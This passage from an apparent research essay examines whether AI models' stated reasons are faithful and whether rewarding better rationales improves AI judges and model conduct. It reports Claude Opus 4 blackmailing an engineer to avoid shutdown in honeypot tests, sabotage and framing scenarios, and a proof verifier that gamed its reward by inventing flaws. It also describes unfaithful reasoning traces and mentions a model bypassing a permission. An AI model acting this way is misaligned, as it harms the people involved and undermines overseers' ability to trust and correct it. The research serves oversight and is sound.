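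OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports a similar gap. When its researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, the models' new reasoning traces helped a monitor more than their direct replies did. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behavior, such as whether the agent used a particular hint. This overlaps with predictiveness, but a monitor is usually used to find out what an agent has just done, while predictiveness is about what the agent would do if the case changed.

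Cue tests have another weakness if they count only the cases in which the cue changed the answer, because a model that blamed the cue every time would get a perfect score. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, added cases in which the model would have given the same answer without the cue. In one set, users described a personal conflict, said who they thought was at fault and asked for a verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts and explained why the model had reached each verdict. It cited the user's opinion every time, even when the opinion had made no difference.

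A good score on a balanced test covers only the planted cue, so the model's other stated reasons might still be unfaithful. A cue can also change an answer without becoming a reason for it, much as Sylvia caused the belief about the leg. Finally, the test stops working when cues no longer change models' answers, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

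Some tests need no planted cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for models that contradict themselves, for example by answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" If the model supports each answer with plausible reasoning, that reasoning probably omits something that influenced the answers. But the contradiction doesn't identify the real cause, and a consistent bias would produce no contradiction.

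### Cutting or altering the reasoning trace

If a model's written reasoning produces its answer, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence and had the model answer from what remained. On algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

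The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One problem said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model continued from the error and calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model then chose 4.67%, so in this case, at least, its answer depended on the written steps.

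Two further experiments tested whether the model used the text in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. Paraphrasing the reasoning left performance about the same, so the model probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. These 2023 models hadn't been trained to reason at length, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

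*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer version of the test, which corrupts a step, deletes everything after it and examines the model's internal states as well as its answer. The test uses only samples with correct final answers, so that wrong answers don't confound the results. These are also the cases in which an outcome reward can't distinguish between agents.

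If altering the trace changes the answer, the trace mattered, but it may still have been incomplete. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the trace was unfaithful, because the model might have worked out an easy problem before writing and then described its method accurately. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

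The method also works only on text that comes before the decision, which is a particular limitation for justifications. If an agent has already decided to keep the logs, rewriting its report can't affect that decision, so a tester has to change the case instead.

### Comparing the justification with changed cases

Mayne and colleagues measured predictiveness directly. They gave 18 models questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted that model's answer to a similar question that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers built the questions separately for one dataset of moral dilemmas. Changing two features at once could catch some cases like D, which a tester would miss by changing one feature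 at a time.

Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, they have gained 10 points out of a possible 30, a normalized gain of one third. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled them. Every model had a positive score, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average score differed widely between subjects, at 42.8% for diabetes questions and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

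In one of those dilemmas, a frontier model behaved much like agent C. A car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died again. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar. GPT-5.2's stated principle supported its first choice, but a reader who relied on it would have predicted the second choice wrongly. Mayne and colleagues list, for ten models, how often an explanation misled all five predictors about the changed case. The rates ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%.

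A prediction can fail even when the explanation is faithful, because some models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, which no explanation can predict. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had causes other than this variation.

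An explanation that helps predict a model's behavior isn't necessarily faithful either. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. The small advantage of a model's own explanations suggests that they contain some information about the model that another model's explanations lack. But most of the gain came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, even one from a model without access to the original model's reasoning.

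The result may also depend on who is predicting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) has both people and models make predictions, and compares their accuracy before and after they see the explanation. Mayne and colleagues report that this study also found positive results.

### CHIVE: finding out what would have changed the answer

Cue tests and tables of patient records cover only the influences that a researcher has thought of in advance. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find the causes of odd behavior in ordinary use. It has four stages:

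1. The system runs the model under study 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior. To qualify, the behavior must occur in at least 30% of the responses. The investigator writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it, and this question stays fixed from then on.
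3. The investigator forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model responds another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Only investigations that average at least 8 out of 10 go into the evaluation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, usually as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared about 57% of the time. Removing the surrounding program made little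 difference, and the error rate was still about 73% after adding a comment that explained what the inputs did. Gemma was apparently relying on what "max" and "min" usually mean, even though its step-by-step account of the arithmetic was correct.

Each investigation costs about one to two dollars and produces a written explanation and measurements of the edits' effects. Karvonen and colleagues use the measurements, rather than the explanation, to test how well other models can predict those effects, because the explanation may be partly wrong or leave out an important cause. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, which leaves out borderline cases. The false claims are still plausible, since each was a hypothesis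 the investigator thought worth testing.

The study first tested whether interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, would help. All three tools read activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labeled features. The predictors saw the conversation and the claim, and could consult a tool up to five times. The scores below give the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

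| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for three of the 479 true claims. The autoencoder also made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered Claude's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

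In one example, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel's goals, although the user hadn't named a channel. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, Claude concluded that fame explained the choice. But Gemma stopped choosing xqc when the default was changed.

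Karvonen and colleagues asked two models why they had behaved as they did, and showed the explanations to five predictors of varying ability. The explanations gave no benefit over reading the conversation. The researchers then trained the models on CHIVE's written explanations. After this training, the models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would have changed the behavior. A justification can therefore become as detailed as a good causal explanation without becoming more accurate.

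These results seem to conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. A model assessing a patient can list the symptoms it weighed, and the list will often apply to the next patient. CHIVE selects for surprising behavior, often mistakes, and a model that misreads a function because of its input names presumably doesn't detect that the names are affecting its answer. Self-explanations may be most useful when a model is deciding by criteria it can state, and least useful when something has gone wrong, which is when oversight most needs them.

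Training on a narrower task worked better. Two models learned to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behavior. They improved substantially on new investigations, including some from a different source of conversations, and came close to matching Claude Opus 4.8. But in a separate comparison of two small models trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. These models had apparently learned general patterns in the data rather than any special insight into themselves.

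CHIVE also found unfaithful reasoning that nobody had planted. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its reasoning trace it gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. The stated reason was plausible enough that no one reading the trace would have had cause to doubt it.

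The method covers only behavior that someone can switch on or off with a clean edit to the prompt, and filters remove cases with vague or tangled causes. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do, because some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the experiment. A developer who can run the experiment doesn't need an explanation, so explanations would be most valuable where it can't be run, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

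In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's system cards, the company's reports on its models. A card may include the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it not viewed the bypass that way. They consider such claims only suggestive when they are based on the output of interpretability tools. The same caution applies to an agent's statement that it kept some files because it had no permission to delete them.

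## Whether rewarding better rationales improves later judgments

AI judges allow a more direct test. A developer can sample several judgments of the same two responses, keep those with the right verdict, and train the judge to prefer the ones with better reasons. If its verdicts on new questions then improve, the training has changed more than the wording of its reasons. The judges in these experiments write their reasons before the verdict, so better reasons can lead directly to better verdicts. An agent that acts first and reports afterwards, like the three with the log files, doesn't get that benefit.

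### How often right verdicts come with poor reasons

Wang and colleagues compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written explanations, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into three to seven points. Each judge listed five reasons, and another model matched them to the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so a judge couldn't get credit for several points with one broad remark.

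On this measure, o3 scores 75% for its judgment of the Tips advertisements, while o3-mini reaches the same verdict but scores 0%. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human points.

Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model behaving well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. A judge that praises emojis instead of counting characters is taking a shortcut, and nothing suggests that it is hiding a goal. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the clearer term "spurious correctness". In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge rightly prefers the more comforting reply, but its reason is that the reply has a bulleted list.

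A judge that misses the experts' points may still have good reasons of its own. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice because the strongest models nearly always agree with the reference reasons. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate of spurious correctness in their results, between 1.6% and 5.6%. This is weak support because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and decided which judgments matched them.

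*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions whose required reasons are easier to specify. Models had to apply written rules to a case, for example to decide whether a basketball transaction complied with league rules. In one example, two reasoning traces both correctly reject a claim. The first rejects it for missing a deadline, although a valid waiver excused the delay. The second recognizes the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage.

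Across six models, an average of 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete justifications. The models were probably right for bad reasons less often than that, because the standard for completeness is strict. In one contract case, one contradicted condition was enough to make the answer negative. The model assessed all three conditions correctly, but its justification counted as incomplete because its final step mentioned only the contradicted one.

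Rewarding verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. After such training, one of Wang and colleagues' judges recovered 21.1% of the human points, down from 25.1%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Lai and colleagues saw a similar change in a 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3. Its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that were spuriously correct also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share hardly changed in their 8-billion-parameter judge.

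### Rewarding the reasons along with the verdict

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplies the verdict score by a score for the reasons. The reasons score is higher when the important points come first. If the experts gave four points, a judge that lists two of them at the top gets 0.5, while one that lists the same two in fourth and fifth place gets about 0.16. Extra reasons at the end don't lower this score and might match another of the experts' points, so the judge has some incentive to pad its list.

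Lai and colleagues used a stricter rule, rewarding their judge only if its verdict was right and its reasons included the decisive difference between the responses, as assessed by a second model. Both studies compared their judge with one trained on verdicts alone. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Study | Judge | Test | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
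| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| | | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| | | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| | | RewardBench 2 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| | | PPE-Preference | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| | | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| | | PPE-Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 |

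The gains are large in one study and mostly small in the other. The tests may explain part of the difference. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench has hard questions about knowledge and reasoning. Careful checking should help more on both than in predicting which answer people liked. The reference reasons also differ. Wang and colleagues got theirs from human experts, whereas Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of theirs, with the winning response already marked in the prompt. The reasons Gemini wrote are rationalizations in the sense used here, since it wrote them to fit a verdict reached on other grounds. They may still be sound, but they could easily miss what made people prefer the winner.

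Even the larger gains don't show that the judges' problem was a lack of good reasons. The human points contain information that a verdict alone doesn't, such as the exact place where a program fails. The combined reward also let the judge learn from comparisons in which all eight sampled verdicts were right, from which it learns nothing when only the verdict is rewarded.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. Keeping them consistent required rewarding the verdict too. So improving a model's reasons doesn't necessarily improve its decision, even when it writes the reasons first.

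The improvement in reasons was also much smaller on unfamiliar material. On HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, the combined reward raised the share of human points recovered from 25.1% to 37.2%. On creative writing, which had different annotators, the share rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Training on verdicts alone had reduced it to 16.8% on that material, so the combined reward mostly prevented a decline.

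Rewarding better rationales for judgments of mathematical proofs improved the rationales but not the judgments. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. When only the score was rewarded, the verifier could earn the reward by correctly giving a flawed proof a low score while listing flaws that did not exist. They therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before. The same model's ratings were used for both the reward and the evaluation, so some of the rise may reflect that model's biases.

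Better analyses were still useful because the verifier was meant to help another model write proofs, and an invented fault would lead that model to try to fix something that was already correct. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results come from the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of checking the faults. Proofs are also a special case, because a proof with a bad step is a wrong answer.

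### Training on decision-matched pairs

Sun and colleagues come closest to the question about the log files, because their method, DECERT, compares judgments with the same correct verdict and doesn't require reference reasons. One of their examples asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gives about 6.62 hours, while response B gives about five minutes because of a conversion error. Two sampled judgments favor A. One identifies the conversion error, while the other calls five minutes "factually correct" and favors A largely for its presentation.

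DECERT has the judge write its observations about each response, a result for each criterion, and then a verdict. It scores the judgment on three qualities, each from 0 to 1:

- Soundness is lower when a claim lacks support or doesn't follow from earlier ones. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on, and each criterion takes the score of its worst claim.
- Coverage measures how many of the important issues the judgment addresses. A separate model, which sees the two responses but not the judgment, lists up to six issues and weights each from 1 to 3. If there are two issues with weights 3 and 1, and the judgment soundly addresses only the minor one, coverage is 0.25.
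- Decision support measures whether the verdict would survive if every criterion the judgment left open went against it.

For science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a judgment establishes that A wins on correctness and on following instructions but leaves the other two open. In the worst case, B wins both of those, so A's margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, which DECERT rescales to a score of 0.65. If the judgment had established only that A wins on correctness, the margin would be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the score 0.40.

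The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. In the light example, the better judgment scores 0.944, 1 and 1, or 0.981 overall. The worse one scores 0.232, 0.5 and 1, or 0.488 overall. Both verdicts follow from the reasoning in the judgments, so the scores differ only in soundness and coverage.

To build the training data, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments for each of about 12,000 comparisons, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. When a group contained both right and wrong verdicts, they paired its highest-scoring judgment with its lowest-scoring one. When all the verdicts were right, they paired the best-justified judgment with the worst-justified, provided the scores differed by more than 0.25. They discarded groups in which every verdict was wrong. This gave about 8,000 pairs, about 3,000 of them decision-matched.

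They first trained 8-billion-parameter models to imitate the best judgments, then used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. The main measure was how often a judge gave the right verdict with the two responses shown in both orders, since many judges favor a response because of its position. Adding the decision-matched pairs raised this from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench, neither of which supplied training data.

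### Could extra data explain the gain?

The judge trained with the decision-matched pairs had more pairs to learn from, so it might have improved regardless of what those pairs contained. The best control would keep the same 3,000 pairs but choose the preferred judgment in each at random. Sun and colleagues don't report this control, but two of their other experiments are relevant.

In one of them, the researchers replaced the cube root with an ordinary average of the three scores and rebuilt the pairs from the same source. A judgment with scores of 1, 1 and 0 then gets two thirds instead of zero. Accuracy in both orders on RM-Bench fell to 43.0%, lower than without any decision-matched pairs. If extra data explained the gain, the exact ranking shouldn't have mattered so much. On JudgeBench, though, accuracy with the average still reached 40.6%, which keeps 1.5 points of the 3.5-point gain.

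The other experiment lowered the required difference in scores from 0.25 to 0.15, which let in more pairs. The results were slightly worse on RM-Bench, at 51.9%, and the same on JudgeBench. The extra pairs didn't help, but they were also less clear-cut. Given both experiments, extra data probably doesn't explain most of the RM-Bench gain, though it could account for a good part of the smaller gain on JudgeBench.

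The gain could have other explanations. The 42.6% on JudgeBench is also the score of the complete method, which uses justification scores to choose the examples for imitation and the pairs with different verdicts. If the comparison used that version, some of the gain may come from those choices. The better judgment in a pair may also often come from GPT-4o, so the smaller models could be learning to imitate a stronger one. A judgment that covers more issues is probably longer too, which gives the judge more text to work with before it decides. That would be a real improvement, but again only for systems that write the justification before deciding.

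The scoring itself is imperfect. Sun and colleagues edited 2,000 judgments to see whether the overall score would fall when it should:

| Edit | How often the score fell noticeably |
|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 89.5% |
| Removed key issues | 67.4% |
| Reversed the verdict | 92.0% |
| Added a true advantage of the losing response | 16.5% |
| Added true but irrelevant details | 20.5% |

The first three edits make a judgment worse, and the last two shouldn't affect its quality. Omitted issues are the hardest fault to catch, probably because the model that lists the issues misses many of them. On 500 examples annotated by people, it found only 29% of the issues they had identified. A judge that learned to leave out inconvenient facts would therefore often go unpenalized. Training with this rough score still helped, perhaps because many of its errors are unsystematic and average out over thousands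 of pairs.

### Do the reasons follow the evidence?

A judge could get high scores from DECERT's scoring models without reasoning any better, so it is useful to measure its reasons independently. Sun and colleagues compared them with human experts' points from Wang and colleagues, which they had not used in training. The score, which rewards listing the experts' points early, was 0.206 for the untrained judge, 0.221 after training without the decision-matched pairs and 0.262 after training with them. All three scores are low, but most of the improvement came from the matched pairs.

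They also tested whether the judge's reasons change when the evidence does, by editing one response in each of 1,000 comparisons so that an important issue changed, for example by correcting an error. With DECERT, the share of reasons that reflected the edit rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen.

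This shows that the judges weren't just reciting stock phrases. But the test measures only whether the stated reasons change, and faithfulness requires that the verdict depend on them. If the investigators finished their work, Agent C could pass the test by no longer mentioning them, while still deciding entirely by the speed of the disk. Sun and colleagues don't claim faithfulness, and they note that models did the scoring and that they tried only two families of 8-billion-parameter models.

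Swapping the order of the responses gives better evidence about what verdicts depend on, because order shouldn't affect a verdict and the swap changes nothing else. On HelpSteer3, the untrained Llama judge was right 63.9% of the time in the original order but only 45.2% of the time in both orders. In 18.7% of comparisons, it was right in the original order but not after the swap. After training, the figures were 73.0% and 60.0%, which reduces that share to 13.0%. DECERT training didn't include swapped pairs or directly reward consistency. The training as a whole therefore seems to have made verdicts depend less on response order, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the decision-matched pairs from the rest of the training.

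### What better judges do for other models

Developers mostly want accurate judges to choose among other models' answers or to train those models. Zhao and colleagues tested the first use. They trained two versions of a 9-billion-parameter evaluator on the same reasoning traces and decisions, one to predict whether the answer was correct and the other to predict whether the justification was complete. They measured how well each version could tell complete from incomplete justifications when every answer was correct. The score is the same ranking measure as in the CHIVE tests, so guessing gives 50%.

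The evaluator trained on justifications scored 69.2%, and the one trained on answers scored 58.9%. The best of 17 existing evaluators scored 57.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best when wrong answers were included, scored 53.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the existing models because their instructions allowed harmless omissions that the benchmark counts as faults. The comparison between the two trained evaluators is fairer, and it shows a clear benefit from learning from justifications.

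Training an evaluator on justifications barely improved its choice of answers. When picking from 16 candidates, the evaluator trained on justifications chose a correct answer 82.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the evaluator without that training and 72.6% for a random pick. With four candidates, it did no better than the other evaluator. It was also an unreliable check on reasoning, catching only 33.6% of the incomplete justifications among correct answers, up from 20.7%. The labels also contain errors, as human reviewers agreed with only 84.2% of the 360 they checked.

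Training another model against a judge is a harder test because it can lead to reward hacking. Lai and colleagues used two existing judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. RRM-32B had more spurious correctness on all three, such as 59.0% against 40.0% on HelpSteer3. When they trained copies of the same model with each judge, the reward rose steadily for both. But on independent tests, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

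This illustrates what equal accuracy can hide, although the two judges differ in many ways besides their reasons. Lai and colleagues' own judges allow a more controlled comparison. Models trained with the 8-billion-parameter judges averaged 57.6 across eight benchmarks when the judge had learned from verdicts alone and 59.7 when it had also learned from reasons. For the 14-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. These differences are larger than most of the differences in the judges' own accuracy, so a judge's reasons may matter more when it is used to train another model than when it is tested.

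However, the gains were uneven. With the smaller judge, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 30.3 to 26.9. The model had scored 32.0 before any of this training. An untrained 8-billion-parameter judge also gave a slightly better average, 58.1, than the one trained on verdicts, so part of the gain from the reasons came from undoing harm caused by verdict training.

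Lai and colleagues measured how often each judge gave both the right verdict and matching reasons. Across the judges they tested, this share correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the results of the models trained by those judges, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. The difference is striking, but it rests on a handful of judges, two of which Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on exactly this measure.

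Wang and colleagues report a similar benefit. A model trained with their judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for a model trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain conditions, such as a word limit, that a careless judge doesn't check.

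### Why better accuracy is not yet safety

These studies support the claim that rewarding better reasons can make AI judges more accurate, with gains ranging from zero to about nine points. They provide little evidence about safety, even though RM-Bench includes a safety category. Results in that category were mixed. Sun and colleagues' Llama judge scored 85.0%, up from 78.4% with training on verdicts alone, but Wang and colleagues' larger judge stayed at 93.6%. More importantly, the questions test whether a judge can recognize the better of two responses. Agent C would do well on them because it can explain exactly why the logs should stay, even though it doesn't act on that explanation.

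The judges also had no evident motive to reach a wrong verdict. They went wrong by taking shortcuts, such as rewarding neat formatting, and a reward for checking the evidence is a natural remedy. The three agents were told to finish quickly, which conflicted with preserving the evidence. A justification reward would have to change how an agent weighs those two aims, and none of these experiments gave a judge conflicting aims.

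The new test questions cover other subjects, but the judge still compares two responses in the same format, and its shortcuts often still work. So these questions also don't differ from training in the way the faster disk does. Reordering the responses, or training another model to please the judge, comes closer to the disk example, because a judge that relies on bad reasons then starts to give wrong verdicts. Average accuracy can be misleading in these cases. The best judge in the table is still wrong on 18% of JudgeBench, and a model trained to please it will drift towards responses that earn reward through mistakes of that sort.

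The experiments that used these judges to train other models come closest to testing conduct. But they measured performance in mathematics, science, coding, writing and following instructions, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would avoid a harmful shortcut that would benefit it.

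## Whether training on good reasons leads to safer conduct in new situations

Developers test how models handle conflicting aims with honeypots, simulated jobs in which a harmful act would help the model reach its goal. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of how it then changed its training.

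### Declining, and explaining why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the longer account, mostly of experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

The first attempt used imitation. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test honeypots, and an AI judge helped select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Training on them reduced misconduct only to 15%.

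Next, the researchers sampled new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, work within established rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined, and they deleted the extra instructions before training. These responses were more likely to reason about ethics and values. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Some of the comparisons were repeated with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

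The reasons in these examples were part of the text a user would see. Extended thinking, which has Claude write a separate reasoning trace, was off in all of these datasets. But in the excerpts Kutasov and colleagues published, the model reasons about its obligations before deciding what to do, so its stated reasons could shape the decision, as they could for the AI judges.

### From giving advice to acting well

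Training on near-copies of a test may fix only the behavior the test measures. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defenses that can act without human approval. Claude asks what caused an earlier outage and suggests ways to speed up approvals. It declines to recommend a number, because it thinks the people who know and run the grid should decide.

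This dataset had only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million in the largest honeypot dataset, but it worked equally well.

| What Sonnet 4 learned from | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Declining the harmful option | 15% |
| Declining it and reasoning about values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times the data | about 1% |
| Advice to users | about 1% |
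| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The advice-trained model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on honeypots had not reduced misconduct on the parts of that assessment that differed from the training data. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the honeypot scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models did. On *AM-Bench* (2026), which scores reasoning and conduct separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and reasoned fully in 99.5% of scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

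The advice result comes closest so far to a test on a faster disk. Agent C could learn to give good advice about preserving evidence and still delete the logs. But the models trained on advice acted better even when they had something to gain from acting badly, so they must have learned more than how to sound responsible.

It is less clear which part of the advice taught them this. Each response began as a draft, written under instructions to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the draft with the relevant section of the constitution in front of it. Without this rewrite, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Omitting the step that improved the users' questions instead raised misconduct only to 2%. Instructions about values had helped a great deal in the honeypot dataset,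 but drafts written under similar instructions surprisingly helped little here. The rewrite clearly mattered, but it could change both the advice and the reasons for it.

### What else differed between the examples

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in training data matter more than the actions. A strict test would compare pairs of responses that make the same decision but give different reasons, but their comparison held constant only that the assistant had not misbehaved when tempted.

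Two published excerpts show how much that leaves open. In one, written without the extra instructions, an assistant that inspects ships declines to sabotage a rival system because sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create new risks. In the other, written with them, an assistant declines to falsify performance data and plans to document the situation, say openly that the criteria are flawed and raise the problem through proper channels. The second assistant reasons more about ethics and also takes more action. A model that imitates it learns a legitimate way to object, which could by itself make blackmail less likely. The first assistant also gives reasons, so the examples behind the 15% result did include some.

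Anthropic's longer account makes clear that the model wrote new responses for the better dataset. The shorter account describes that dataset as the same responses rewritten to include deliberation about values, which would be closer to a matched comparison.

The extra instructions are another possible explanation. When a developer generates responses under a prompt and then trains on them without it, the model learns to behave as if the prompt were always there. Here the instructions were to oppose deception and defer to people, so the model may have learned those dispositions from many features of the responses, with the stated reasons as a by-product. Kutasov and colleagues could have tested this by removing the reasons from the responses and training on the rest, but they don't report doing so. They can rule out imitation of a stronger model in the advice dataset, since Sonnet 4 wrote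 those responses itself.

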